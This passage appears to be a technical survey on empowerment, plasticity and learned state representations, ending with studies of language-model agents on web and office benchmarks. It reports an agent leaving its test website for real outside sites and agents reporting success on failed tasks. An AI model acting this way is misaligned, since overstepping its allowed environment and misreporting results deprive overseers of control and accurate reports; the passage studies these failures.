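Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, correct for this. They work with costs instead of rewards, so their limit is the lowest cost any controller could achieve. Suppose a controller achieves an average cost of $J$. It can't have let the state wander further than $J$ allows, which limits the information its sensor can have provided. That information in turn implies a minimum cost, $\Phi(J)$. The lower the cost, the less the sensor can provide and the higher this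 minimum becomes. The best achievable cost therefore can't be lower than the value at which the two agree,

$$J_{\text{sc}}=\Phi(J_{\text{sc}}).$$

They tested the limit on a simple linear system whose best possible cost is known. The limit was more than 80% of that cost with a very noisy sensor, and more than half with a moderately noisy one. In a second test, a simulated car followed a figure-eight track and sensed its position but not its heading. With an accurate sensor, the limit was only about 10% of the cost of the controller they tried, but the version based on uncontrolled motion was negative, which is uninformative because the cost can't be negative.

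A larger memory doesn't remove such limits either. *Finite Reliability Representations* (2026) proves that sensor noise leaves a gap between a controller and an ideal one with perfect sensing, even if the controller can represent everything it has learned without loss. Actuator noise also leaves a gap, because the agent has to choose its action before the noise occurs.

### Plasticity, the flow from readings to actions

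The conservation law treats the two directions alike. Abel and colleagues define an agent's plasticity as the second of these, the directed information from its observations to its actions. Like empowerment, plasticity can be a maximum, in this case over a set of environments the agent might face.

An agent's actions are its environment's inputs, and the agent's observations are the environment's outputs. Swapping inputs and outputs turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent, so an agent's plasticity equals its environment's empowerment, and its empowerment equals its environment's plasticity. Abel and colleagues illustrate this with two poker players, Alice and Bob, each of whom is the other's environment. The more Alice's bets can influence Bob's, the more empowerment she has and the more plasticity he has.

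They also prove a trade-off between the two flows. For one agent in one environment over one period, the flows add up to the mutual information between actions and observations. This sum can't exceed the information that the actions alone or the observations alone could carry, so if one flow reaches the lower of these limits, the other must be zero.

The lamp example covers the whole range. Before each run, the agent decides at random whether the lamp should end up on, and it toggles the lamp when necessary.

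| How often the agent wants the lamp on | Flow from actions to readings (bits) | Flow from readings to actions (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 100% | 0 | 1.00 |

The last column is also how much the agent reduces the uncertainty about the lamp, so in each row the agent gets the full benefit that Touchette and Lloyd's theorem allows.

The trade-off limits what an agent does, not what it could do. All four agents in the table could have chosen the lamp's final state, so each has 1 bit of empowerment in the usual sense. A designer can therefore make an agent respond to what it sees without reducing its potential control. Abel and colleagues also point out that the trade-off holds only within a single period, so an agent could alternate between influencing its surroundings and being influenced by them.

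The first row shows a weakness in the measure. An agent that wants the lamp on half the time has no plasticity, even though it has to look at the lamp to get what it wants. Its second action depends on both what it sees and what it wants, so the action looks unrelated to the reading to anyone who doesn't know what the agent wants. The record of its actions and readings has the same probabilities as that of an agent that toggles the lamp at random without looking.

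Plasticity is also always zero in a deterministic environment. On the grid with the visible, pushable box, an agent that starts from a known place has up to 7.79 bits of empowerment over five steps but no plasticity, because its actions determine everything it will see. Abel and colleagues admit that this may seem puzzling and suggest measuring the influence of observations on the agent's memory instead, since an agent that has forgotten part of its past can still find a predictable world surprising.

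In machine learning, plasticity usually means a neural network's ability to keep learning, which it can lose after long training. Under the new, broader definition, a thermostat that follows a fixed rule has plasticity if the weather is unpredictable, even though it never learns. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent exactly when it has some plasticity and some empowerment, and the thermostat would qualify by that test.

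Lucas and Precup (2026) tried to maximise plasticity directly in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, using a step-by-step approximation that they acknowledge doesn't match the directed information exactly. In a world with two states, only one of which lets the agent control what happens next, their agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Whenever it reached the controllable state, it took the action that led back out.

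In a larger test, the agent could cross one bridge to a room where every action sent it to a random cell, or another to a room where it could move freely. It went to the random room, where there was always something new to react to. An agent seeking empowerment would have had good reason to take the other bridge, since all actions have the same effect in the random room.

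## Cameras: learning which parts of an image the agent controls

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm needs the probability of every possible sensor reading after each action sequence, but a camera has too many possible readings to list. Even a black-and-white image of 20 by 20 pixels has $2^{400}$ possible values.

Filling in the table from experience doesn't work either. Suppose a robot takes one of four actions at random before each of 14,000 photographs, and no two are exactly alike. Each photograph follows only one action, so the table describes a perfect channel that carries 2 bits, even if the camera is pointing at a television and the robot isn't in the picture.

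The usual solution is an encoder, a neural network that turns each image into a short summary. The summary replaces the sensor reading in all later calculations. By the data-processing inequality, it can't give the agent more control than the full image does. If the summary omits something the agent can move, the agent is in the same position as the agent that couldn't see its box. What the summary omits depends on what researchers train the network to do. Much of what changes in front of a camera is unrelated to the agent.

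### Guessing the action

Mohamed and Rezende (2015), in *Variational Information Maximisation for Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, were the first to estimate empowerment from pixels. They trained a network to guess a series of actions $a$ from the image $s$ before it and the image $s'$ after it. The mutual information is $H(A\mid s)-H(A\mid S',s)$. Its second term depends on the true probability of each series of actions given the two images, which nobody knows. Using the network's guesses $q$ instead gives what statisticians call a variational lower bound:

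$$I(A;S'\mid s)\;\ge\;H(A\mid s)+\mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 q(a\mid s,s')\big].$$

The left side exceeds the right by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the true probabilities and the guesses, a measure of mismatch that is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The agent can estimate the right side by acting and recording what happens, without knowing the probability of any image.

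For the tap that errs one time in four, with both settings used equally often, a guesser who feels hot water and assigns 75% probability to the hot setting gets the true value, 0.19 bits. At 60% the bound is 0.12 bits, and at 95% it is −0.14 bits, which is correct but useless. The test has to use images that were not in the training set, because a network that had memorised all 14,000 photographs would guess every action correctly and again give an estimate of 2 bits.

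Mohamed and Rezende trained a second network to choose action sequences that the first could recognise from their results. They compared their five-step estimates with exact values in rooms of at most 400 positions, which the agent saw as 20-by-20-pixel images. The estimates were highest in the same places as the exact values, such as the centre of a large room. They were also high near a movable box, near a key the agent hadn't yet picked up, and near the door once it had the key.

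Mohamed and Rezende argue that learning from pixels frees the researcher from choosing what to include in the agent's state. That is true when a box is in plain view and nothing else in the room moves, but if the room also has a television, the researcher has to decide how to make the network ignore it.

Their method is now a baseline for newer ones, including the one in *Scaling Empowered Agents* (2026). That paper also compares its method with LatentGCE, a 2021 method that learns a summary in which actions have linear effects with Gaussian noise, so a formula gives the capacity. Both earlier methods are open-loop. *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) works from recorded data. It learns $K$ different behaviours, or skills, and compares how likely an outcome is under one skill with its average likelihood under all of them. The empowerment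 estimate can't exceed $\log_2 K$, so with 16 skills it is at most 4 bits.

### From guesses to a map

Guessing actions can also train the encoder itself. Lamb, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *Guaranteed Discovery of Control-Endogenous Latent States with Multi-Step Inverse Models*, use it to find a small set of states that describe only what the agent controls. Their method, AC-State, works as follows:

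1. Let the agent act at random, and record every image $x_t$ and action $a_t$.
2. Pick a random moment $t$ and a random gap $k$ of between 1 and $K$ steps.
3. Use the encoder $f$ to give each of the images $x_t$ and $x_{t+k}$ a code from a limited list.
4. Have a second network guess the first action from the two codes and the gap, and score it by
$$\mathcal{L}=-\log P\big(a_t\mid f(x_t),f(x_{t+k});k\big).$$
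5. Add a penalty for the information the codes contain about the images, and adjust both networks to lower the total. Return to step 2 until the total stops falling.
6. Encode all the images, and count how often each action leads from one code to another.

Because the actions are random, the picture on a television doesn't help in guessing them, so the penalty removes it from the codes. The codes keep the agent's position, which does help. The counts in step 6 form a map like the one of the ten-by-ten maze. If nothing on the map is random, the agent's empowerment is again the logarithm of the number of codes it can reach.

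Lamb and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that moved at random between nine positions in a three-by-three grid, with walls between some of them. They surrounded the arm with a television playing a video at double speed, flashing lights, a colour-changing lamp and four toy drinking birds, while people moved about behind it. They collected 14,000 images in six hours and moved or removed some of the distractions in the last half hour. They evaluated each encoder by training another network to predict the arm's true position from the encoder's codes.

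| What the encoder learns to do | Position read correctly | Error in the map of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the image | 20.8% | 82.2% |
| Predict the next image | 21.3% | 76.4% |
| Tell images apart | 33.1% | 66.1% |
| Guess the action from consecutive images | 86.8% | 16.6% |
| Guess the first action from images up to $K$ steps apart (AC-State) | 99.8% | 0.5% |

When the researchers trained a network to redraw the scene from the AC-State codes, the arm appeared in the right place and the television was blank. Encoders that had to reconstruct or predict images used much of their capacity on the distractions.

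The encoder that used consecutive images also ignored the distractions, but it gave the same code to all three positions in the middle row. The arm couldn't move directly between these positions, so merging them didn't make any single move harder to guess. Separate codes do help a network guess the first of two moves. Suppose the arm starts at the top centre and can move sideways along the top row. If it is at the middle left two moves later, its first move was to the left, but if it is at the middle centre, its first move can't have been to the left.

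Lamb and colleagues tested the encoder in a simulation of nine side-by-side mazes, each with an agent moving at random. They trained it on the actions of one agent, and after 3,000 samples its codes described that agent's position almost perfectly and left out the positions of the other eight. All nine agents moved by the same kind of random policy, so only the record of actions distinguished the one the encoder should follow.

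Lamb and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and perfect training, the smallest encoder that guesses as well as possible finds exactly the controllable states. The proof makes strong assumptions about the world:

- The controllable part has a finite number of states and changes without chance.
- The agent can get from any state to any other, which rules out robots that can break or get stuck.
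- Each image fully reveals the state.
- Nothing outside the agent's control affects what its actions do.
- The agent tries every action in every state, and the distractions don't influence its choices.

Real scenes can easily break these conditions. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (2026) points out that a moving background or camera can hide the agent's state. *Learning to Perceive the World Through Control* (Bastankhah, Broderick and Eysenbach, 2026) found that AC-State's codes depended on the noise if the agent's actions during data collection depended even partly on it.

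### How many steps ahead

Lamb and colleagues also assumed that looking $D$ steps ahead is enough, where $D$ is the most steps the agent could need to get from one state to another. Levine, Stone and Zhang (2024) showed in *Multistep Inverse Is Not All You Need* that this is wrong. In one of their examples, an agent at a junction $a$ can take a short loop, $a\to d\to a$, or a long one, $a\to b\to c\to a$. It has no choice anywhere else, and $D$ is 3.

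An encoder trained with gaps of up to three steps can give $c$ and $d$ the same code, because no starting place leads to both in the same number of steps until that number reaches four. After four steps from the junction, the agent can be in any of the four places, depending on which loops it takes. Its empowerment is therefore 2 bits, but only 1.58 bits if its sensor is a learned code that doesn't distinguish $c$ from $d$.

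Levine and colleagues prove that $2D^2+D$ steps are always enough if every pair of states has such a common starting place. For $D=3$ that is 21 steps. If the world is periodic, though, there may be no number of steps that is enough. For example, an agent that has to move at every step on a chessboard can never reach a black square and a white one from the same start in the same number of steps.

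Their remedy, ACDF, also trains the encoder to make the next code predictable from the current code and the action. In an image-based maze, AC-State and ACDF both succeeded in all 20 training runs. In a periodic version of the maze, AC-State succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs, while ACDF succeeded in 19. Levine and colleagues concede that AC-State's failures are "edge cases". $D$ steps are enough if there is at least one state where some action leaves the agent in place. The robot arm had many such states because of its walls.

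An encoder can sometimes merge states without losing anything the agent controls. Lamb and colleagues illustrate the weakness of one-step guessing with a ring of six places, where the agent has to step one way or the other each time. An encoder can merge opposite places without making the guesses worse, and looking further ahead doesn't separate them either. If the places are numbered in order around the ring, one place in each opposite pair is odd and the other is even. The agent can't control whether it is on an odd or even place, because that depends only on where it started and how many steps it has taken.

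### Distracting backgrounds

Other researchers have used action guessing to help agents that learn from rewards. Bharadhwaj, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2022), in *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL*, trained simulated robots in front of videos that changed every 50 steps, some of which showed a similar robot moving. If $Z_t$ is the summary of the image at time $t$, their method gives priority to

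$$I(A_{t-1};Z_t\mid Z_{t-1}),$$

which they estimate with the same variational bound. It also gives priority to predicting the reward and the next summary, and only the remaining capacity goes to the image in general. Their agents earned up to 20% more reward than competing agents after a million steps.

The experiment doesn't show how much of this gain came from better summaries. The agents were also rewarded for taking actions that were easy to guess, which helped them explore. Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested versions without this second use of empowerment, but they didn't test one that removed only the encoder's empowerment term.

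*Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) gives clearer evidence about what the summaries contain. It trains an encoder to predict its own next summary. The encoder could do this trivially by giving every image the same summary, so the network must also guess the action, which rules out that solution.

Ivashkov and colleagues tested the method on images of coloured dots, using summaries of 64 numbers. For one dot that the agent could move in two dimensions, the summaries varied in only two independent directions. With two separately controlled dots, they varied in four. When a second dot moved at random, the summaries still varied in only two, so the encoder had dropped the dot that the agent couldn't control. They note that the earlier guarantees don't apply to their method, which uses continuous states and guesses only one step at a time.

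*TaskSense* (2026) trains a network to select the relevant parts of an image. For a simulated running cheetah, it selected mainly the legs, with or without a moving background. When the researchers removed action guessing from the training, the selection became diffuse.

The method needs a record of the actions. Some robots learn from videos without one, by inferring "actions" from whatever changes between frames. *BooST* (2026) added a moving person to the scene and found that this distraction affected the summaries such methods produce. Its own method, which has to reconstruct the robot's recorded actions, was less affected.

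Bastankhah and colleagues don't need a suitable set of recorded data, because their agent seeks empowerment while it learns. A network predicts which skill the agent used, based on the states where the agent began and ended. In tests that included a simulated maze and images of a kitchen, the learned summaries varied roughly a thousand times more with the relevant parts of the state than with added noise.

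They also found that the agent needs one summary for where it starts and another for where it ends. Suppose a door is locked or open with equal probability, whatever the agent does. The door's state gives no information about the agent's actions, so the ending summary can omit it. But if the agent starts beside the door, that state determines where it can go, so the starting summary has to include it. In another small example, two places offer the same future, but the agent reaches them by different skills. Forcing the ending summary to treat them as the same reduced empowerment from 1 bit to zero.

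### The traffic light

A summary based on guessing actions can leave out something that the agent can't change but needs to know. Suppose a car at a junction can wait or go, and the light is equally likely to be red or green. Going on green earns 1 point, going on red loses 10, and waiting earns nothing.

The car's position before and after is enough to identify its action, because the car has crossed the junction exactly when it chose to go. The car therefore has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not its summary includes the colour of the light, so a penalty on extra information removes the colour from the summary. The car needs the colour to go only on green, which earns half a point on average. If it can't tell when the light is green, it can do no better than wait forever, since going every time loses 4.5 points on average.

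The light changes only the consequences of the car's movements, which one-step empowerment doesn't measure, but a barrier across the road could stop the car from moving. If the barrier is down half the time, a car that hasn't moved may have chosen to wait or may have tried to go, and the barrier's position helps to tell which. Knowing that position raises empowerment from 0.32 to 0.5 bits, as with the tap whose boiler lights half the time, so keeping it helps an encoder that guesses actions.

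Bastankhah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, their summary of the final state keeps everything that affects what the agent's actions do. The conditions include a deterministic world in which any two relevant states can follow from the same start after the same number of steps. A barrier that moves on a fixed timetable doesn't meet this requirement, because from a given start it can be in only one position after a given number of steps. The barrier should instead appear in the summary of the starting state, as the door does.

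If a crash leaves the car unable to move, looking further ahead can make the network represent the light again. A car that is wrecked two steps later may have gone immediately or waited first. If the light was green at first, the car must have waited, so the light's colour now helps the network guess the first action. But the network can learn this only from recorded crashes, and the guarantee for AC-State does not cover worlds with permanent damage.

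Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, also mention the traffic light. They prove that a summary can be optimal for guessing actions but inadequate for a task, even if it must also predict the current reward. The summary has to distinguish a crash from a safe crossing once either has happened. But a waiting car gets no reward under either light, so the summary can leave out the light's colour.

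They prove that a summary does work if, together with the action, it gives as much information as possible about the next summary. A summary that distinguishes a crash from a safe crossing must then also include the colour of the light, which is needed to predict which will follow. The drawback is that such a summary also keeps anything else that is predictable, including a video looping on a television. ACDF also predicts its next code, but this doesn't ensure that the code includes the light's colour, because codes that describe only the car's position can be perfectly predictable.

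Other remedies use the reward to decide which uncontrollable things to keep. Bharadhwaj and colleagues require the summary to predict both the reward and the next summary, which should preserve the light. An earlier method, Denoised MDP, sorts information by whether the agent controls it and whether it affects the reward. According to *Learning Latent Dynamic Robust Representations for World Models* (2024), Denoised MDP treats only information that meets both conditions as useful, so it tends to miss things like the light.

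*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two distinctions but keeps all four groups, so the light falls in the group that is uncontrollable but relevant to the reward. In tests without distractions, the model scored 14% higher than the one it was built on. In the paper's analysis, changing the background affected the groups that were irrelevant to the reward but not the relevant ones.

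These remedies work only if someone sets a task first. Without one, a traffic light and a television are both changing pictures that the car can't influence. An encoder trained to guess actions drops both, and one trained to predict as much as possible keeps both if they are predictable. A reward can separate them, but Bastankhah and colleagues point out that a summary shaped by one reward may leave out what the agent needs for another task.

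## Language-model agents: text as sensor, notes as memory

A language model is a program that continues a text. It becomes an agent when another program carries out the commands it writes and puts the results into its next prompt, the text it has to continue. The sensor reading $S$ is the newest part of that prompt, such as a web page or a tool's reply. The action $A$ is the message or command the model writes, and $R$ includes the websites, files and databases behind the pages. The model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so its memory $M$ consists of the earlier steps kept in the prompt, plus any saved notes. (A notes file can also count as surroundings, depending on where one draws the agent's boundary.)

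A researcher can therefore lengthen an agent's memory by pasting in more of its earlier steps, or change its sensor by describing the page differently, without retraining the model. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) varied the memory, among other things, and estimated how much influence the agents had in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. They wanted a measure of ability that doesn't depend on people writing and scoring tasks.

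Effective empowerment measures the influence an agent exerts over hidden states of the world with its actual policy, whereas the original empowerment measures the most influence the agent could exert over its sensor readings.

### Estimating influence from text

Let $s_t$ be the state of the world, $A_t$ the agent's action and $S_*$ the state a random number of steps later. A gap of $k$ steps has probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^k$, with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so near futures count more than distant ones. Effective empowerment is the average

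$$\mathcal{E}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{s_t}\big[I(A_t;S_*\mid s_t)\big]$$

over the states the agent meets while following its usual policy $\pi$.

Counting how often each state follows each action doesn't work well with text. "The agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" describe the same state, but a count treats them as two. Song and colleagues' method, EELMA, compares texts by meaning instead:

1. Run the agent on many tasks, and record the text $o$ it sees and the action $a$ it takes at every step.
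2. For each step in the sample, pick a later text $o_*$ from the same run.
3. Convert all three into short lists of numbers with a pretrained text encoder and a small trainable network.
4. Train one score, $f(o,o_*)$, for how well the later text fits the earlier one, and another, $f(o,a,o_*)$, that also takes the action into account. Both should be higher for the true later text than for texts from other runs.
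5. Subtract the first score from the second. Ideally, the first approximates $\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o)}{P(o_*)}$ and the second $\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*)}$, so $P(o_*)$ cancels:
$$f(o,a,o_*)-f(o,o_*)\approx\log\frac{P(o_*\mid o,a)}{P(o_*\mid o)}.$$
6. Average the differences over the whole sample.

Suppose an agent follows each of two links half the time, and each link leads to a different page. The next page has probability 1 if the action is known and 1/2 if it isn't, so the difference in log probability is $\log_2 2=1$ bit.

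The variational bound used with cameras can't exceed the true value, apart from sampling error. EELMA's estimates, however, can be too high, too low or even negative, because it subtracts one approximation from another.

### Two games with known states

Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two games in which they could also count the true states. In one, the agent moves around a five-by-five grid with boxes. The other is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the agent moves four disks between three rods and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In both, the agent reads a description of the position and writes its move.

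The estimates ranked the states similarly to the counts, with rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 (1 would be perfect agreement). An agent shut into two squares by fixed boxes had very little influence. One with an open route had more, and one that could move the boxes had even more.

The evidence that EELMA copes with varied wording is weaker. The paper's main results give a typical error of 0.127 bits when another language model reworded the Tower of Hanoi positions, compared with 0.438 bits for counting. But an appendix gives a mean estimate of 0.025 bits for reworded positions, where the true mean was 0.295 bits. A mean that is 0.27 bits too low doesn't fit with a typical error of 0.127 bits, unless the two results weight the states differently. In the grid, the estimates stayed close to the true values in both the main results and the appendix.

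### Reasoning, memory, size and difficulty

Removing the instruction to reason step by step before each move had the largest effect. Effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

Memory had a smaller effect. The researchers gave the agent its responses from the previous zero, one, two or three steps. The agent's influence increased with each added step, most clearly in the Tower of Hanoi, where it rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 bits.

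Influence grew with model size among the Qwen2.5 models but not among the Gemma 3 or Llama 3.2 models. Closed models, which their developers don't release for download, generally scored higher than open ones. Among the closed models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored higher than the cheaper GPT-4o-mini.

The researchers made the games harder by increasing the number of boxes from four to seven, on a smaller grid, and the number of disks from three to five. They compared the agents' influence with a maximum calculated using the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. As the games got harder, the agents achieved a smaller share of that maximum, and their average reward fell. Average reward also rose and fell with influence when the researchers varied the reasoning, memory and model.

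In the Tower of Hanoi, the agent sees the whole position at every step and each move has only one possible result, so remembering earlier steps gives it no new information about what its next move can do. Its empowerment in the original sense is therefore the same with or without memory. Memory does change how the agent behaves, perhaps because it makes the agent less likely to undo a move it has just made.

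### Websites and customer service

The next test used WebArena, a set of working copies of websites on which agents carry out everyday tasks. Song and colleagues compared effective empowerment with discounted reward, in which a success counts for less the more steps it takes. The rank correlations were 0.83 to 0.94 on GitLab, Reddit and the administration pages of a shop, but there was no clear relation on the shop's public pages. The researchers suggest the difficulty there was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site.

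The table gives the effective empowerment and the share of tasks completed for three of the four models. All three are well behind the best models of late 2026.

| Site | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitLab | 0.42 bits, 11% | 0.51 bits, 14% | 0.38 bits, 12% |
| Reddit | 0.42 bits, 5% | 0.71 bits, 14% | 0.39 bits, 17% |
| Shop administration | 0.36 bits, 9% | 0.46 bits, 15% | 0.36 bits, 17% |
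| Shop | 0.50 bits, 16% | 0.69 bits, 13% | 0.55 bits, 15% |

On Reddit, o3 completed the most tasks but had the least influence of the three. It took about 20 steps per success, compared with GPT-4o's 14, and so earned less discounted reward. The high correlations therefore reflect how quickly the agents succeeded as well as how often.

Across all 16 combinations of model and site, the correlation was only 0.39. Chance alone would produce a correlation at least that far from zero about one time in seven. Simpler measures, such as the variety of pages visited (0.16), correlated even more weakly.

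In the Reddit tests, the fourth model, Qwen2.5-32B, had high influence but did poorly at the tasks. In 43 of its 106 runs, it left the test copy of Reddit for outside sites, often the real Reddit. Its actions affected what it saw but didn't help with the task.

On τ-bench, a simulated customer-service job, three Qwen2.5 models acted by calling tools. In the airline tasks, influence and reward both rose with model size, with influence going from 0.59 to 0.74 bits. In the retail tasks, of which the models completed only 3 to 7%, influence fell as model size rose. The smaller models made up many different invalid commands, which produced many different error messages, and EELMA counted this variety as influence.

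Theory gives some reason to expect a link between effective empowerment and reward. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024), which introduced the measure, proves that over long horizons effective empowerment sets a lower limit on the square of an agent's average reward. The proof assumes that rewards are spread evenly over all states, that every state is reachable, and that the agent is more likely to take actions that lead to more reward. Real tasks usually reward a few particular outcomes, so an agent can have a lot of influence over outcomes that earn no reward.

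### Remembering a password

In another WebArena test, GPT-4o had to find a username and password on one page and type them into another. With a memory of one step, it logged in on 137 of 182 runs. Without memory, it failed all 20 runs. GPT-4o-mini failed all 182 runs even with one step of memory. One step of memory can be enough, presumably because the agent can copy the password from each response into the next.

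Here, unlike in the Tower of Hanoi, memory holds information the agent needs but can no longer see. Song and colleagues found that typing valid login details had an average effective empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 bits for invalid ones. The true value can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details must be at least 0.09 bits too low. For usernames alone, the difference between valid and invalid entries could have been due to chance. Song and colleagues suggest using such estimates to detect when an agent gains more access than its developers intended.

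### A form that changes a database

Suppose an agent submits a form that sets a customer's record to one of two values, and the next page shows "Saved" either way. If the agent chooses each value half the time, its choice has 1 bit of influence over the database and none over the next page. Under Song and colleagues' definition, the agent has that bit immediately, but under the original definition it has none until it later reads the record.

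EELMA works only from text, so it can't detect the bit either unless the record appears on a later page in the recorded runs. If each text depended only on the state of the world, then by the data-processing inequality the agent could have no more influence over the texts than over the states. But error messages also depend on the command. An invalid command can produce its own message without changing the database, so influence over text can also exceed influence over states. The retail agents had control over their readings, which the original definition would count, but little useful control over the shop.

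*OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office tasks, includes a real case similar to the form example. An agent had to turn off a user's automatic email reply. It stored the new setting as text, but the system treats any non-empty text as "on". The call returned no error and the agent reported success, but the automatic reply stayed on. Only a check of the value's type in the database revealed the mistake.

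*World of Workflows* (Gupta, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such hidden effects matter, using a test built on ServiceNow, a business software system, with more than 4,000 rules that can change records without the agent seeing it. In one example, an agent assigns equipment to an employee. Having more than three items lowers the employee's security clearance, which can make some of their equipment off limits. The agent sees only that each assignment succeeded.

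Agents attempted 50 tasks, seeing either the tools' replies alone or the replies plus a log of every change in the database. The table gives the share of tasks they completed without breaking a rule they had been told to follow.

| Model | Tool replies only | Replies and change log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 6% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8% | 14% |

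The log gave the agents no new commands, so the motor channel was the same in both columns and the improvement came from the sensor. But the agents still failed at least 70% of the tasks. The log shows changes only after they happen and doesn't explain the rules behind them. It also raised the average cost per task, for example from $0.14 to $0.41 for GPT-5.1.

As with the unseen box, the agent's influence over hidden states matters more to someone responsible for the database, while the original measure is more useful for studying what the agent can check and correct for itself.

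### Two buttons, one of them never pressed

Suppose an agent has two working buttons, one that turns a lamp on and one that turns it off, and always presses the first. It still has a capacity of 1 bit, but its effective empowerment is zero. Belikov notes in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) that the influence of an actual policy is only a lower bound on the capacity. This bound can be very weak, according to *Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration*.

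The original measure would be of little use for comparing language models. Two models that use the same browser and start on the same page can write the same commands, so their capacity is the same. The measure would also credit both with being able to type the correct password, even if neither knows it, because the password is one of the strings they could type. Effective empowerment instead reflects what an agent knows how to do. It is also easier to estimate, because records of an agent's behaviour contain only the actions it took.

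Anyone deciding what an agent should have access to needs to know the capacity. An agent that has never used its permission to delete files shows no influence through that permission, but a new instruction could lead it to start deleting them. Low effective empowerment therefore doesn't show that an agent is harmless. It also doesn't show that an agent is incompetent, since one that always presses the right button scores zero too.

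Using the agent's actual policy to measure influence also brings back the problem of the umbrella and the rain, in which a common cause makes an action look influential. Suppose an agent presses an "on" or "off" button twice, and only the second press affects the lamp. Its goal is to have the lamp on in half of its runs and off in the other half, and it presses the matching button both times. The first press has no effect, but it predicts the lamp's state perfectly, so its measured influence is 1 bit.

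Song and colleagues varied the goals from run to run and left them out of the estimator, so some of the influence they measured may not be causal. That could also help explain why the estimates rise with reward. If an agent heads reliably for its goal, each move is a good predictor of where it will end up. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones would show how much of the influence is causal.

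### More detailed pages

A web agent usually reads an accessibility tree, a compact outline of a page's buttons, links and text fields. The full HTML is more than eight times as long, but it also describes the layout. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 330 office tasks in ServiceNow.

| Model | Accessibility tree | HTML |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, high reasoning effort | 55.8% | 73.3% |
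| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 67.0% |
| gpt-oss-20b, high reasoning effort | 46.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18.2% | 3.6% |

With HTML, the stronger models less often tried to click elements covered by others, probably because the code shows which elements are on top. The weaker gpt-oss-20b more often referred to nonexistent elements. The more detailed sensor made these weaker models less capable because they couldn't ignore the extra detail. In the theory of channels, extra detail can't reduce control because the agent can ignore it.

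Enomoto and colleagues also varied the number of earlier pages in the prompt while keeping the accessibility tree. Including four earlier pages instead of none raised success from 55.8 to 58.8% for GPT-5.1 and from 28.5 to 39.4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning tightly limited. Agents with more history tended to repeat their last action less often. This fits the Tower of Hanoi result, although here the earlier pages may also have contained information that was no longer on the screen.

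### When a tool fails quietly

An agent can also fail to notice that something is wrong even when it has all the information it needs. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, interfered with one tool call per run in simulated jobs such as booking travel. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of runs when the tool returned an error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value. They reported problems in 26.8% of runs when Kraishan had changed nothing. Telling the agents to check each result made no difference, and models trained to reason at length noticed problems less often than ordinary counterparts.

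Changing the text agents read worked better than that instruction. In *Outcome Monitors* (2026), a separate program added a notice to the tool's reply whenever it detected a silent failure. Agents completed 90 of 320 jobs with the notices, compared with 35 without them. The notices also listed substitute tools, so not all of the gain came from better sensing.

*Done Is Not Correct* (2026) tested agents that draw objects with design software. Agents that worked in a single attempt succeeded 64.1% of the time, and in 22 of their 156 attempts they failed but reported success. When agents measured the object before declaring it finished, success rose to 77.6% and false reports fell to 5. Closed-loop control has this advantage because an agent that measures its work can still correct it.

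### Memory from one session to the next

When a job takes several sessions, the earlier text may no longer fit in the prompt. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on linked tasks, such as buying a camera in one session and a compatible lens in a later one. It gave the same model either its whole history or one of several memory systems.

In web searches that added a new condition each session, the model found the final answer 6% of the time with its whole history in the prompt, and 28% of the time with a keyword search that retrieved relevant parts of the history. These histories averaged over 120,000 tokens (words or parts of words). In the shopping tasks, the model completed 1% with its whole history and none with any of the memory systems.

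When a task depended on exact details from earlier sessions, systems that retrieved passages of the original text generally performed better than those that condensed it into notes. A summary, like a context automaton, can discard details that a later task will need. He et al. also found that agents sometimes failed to use the right information even when they had it available.

*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) gave phone agents three attempts at each task. One agent with long-term memory raised its success rate from 50.0 to 78.6% on tasks in a single app, and from 10.0 to 30.0% on tasks involving four apps. Retrying can raise success without any learning, since three independent attempts would bring 50% to 87.5% and 10% to 27.1%. Most agents without long-term memory hardly improved after their first attempt, which is better evidence that memory helps.
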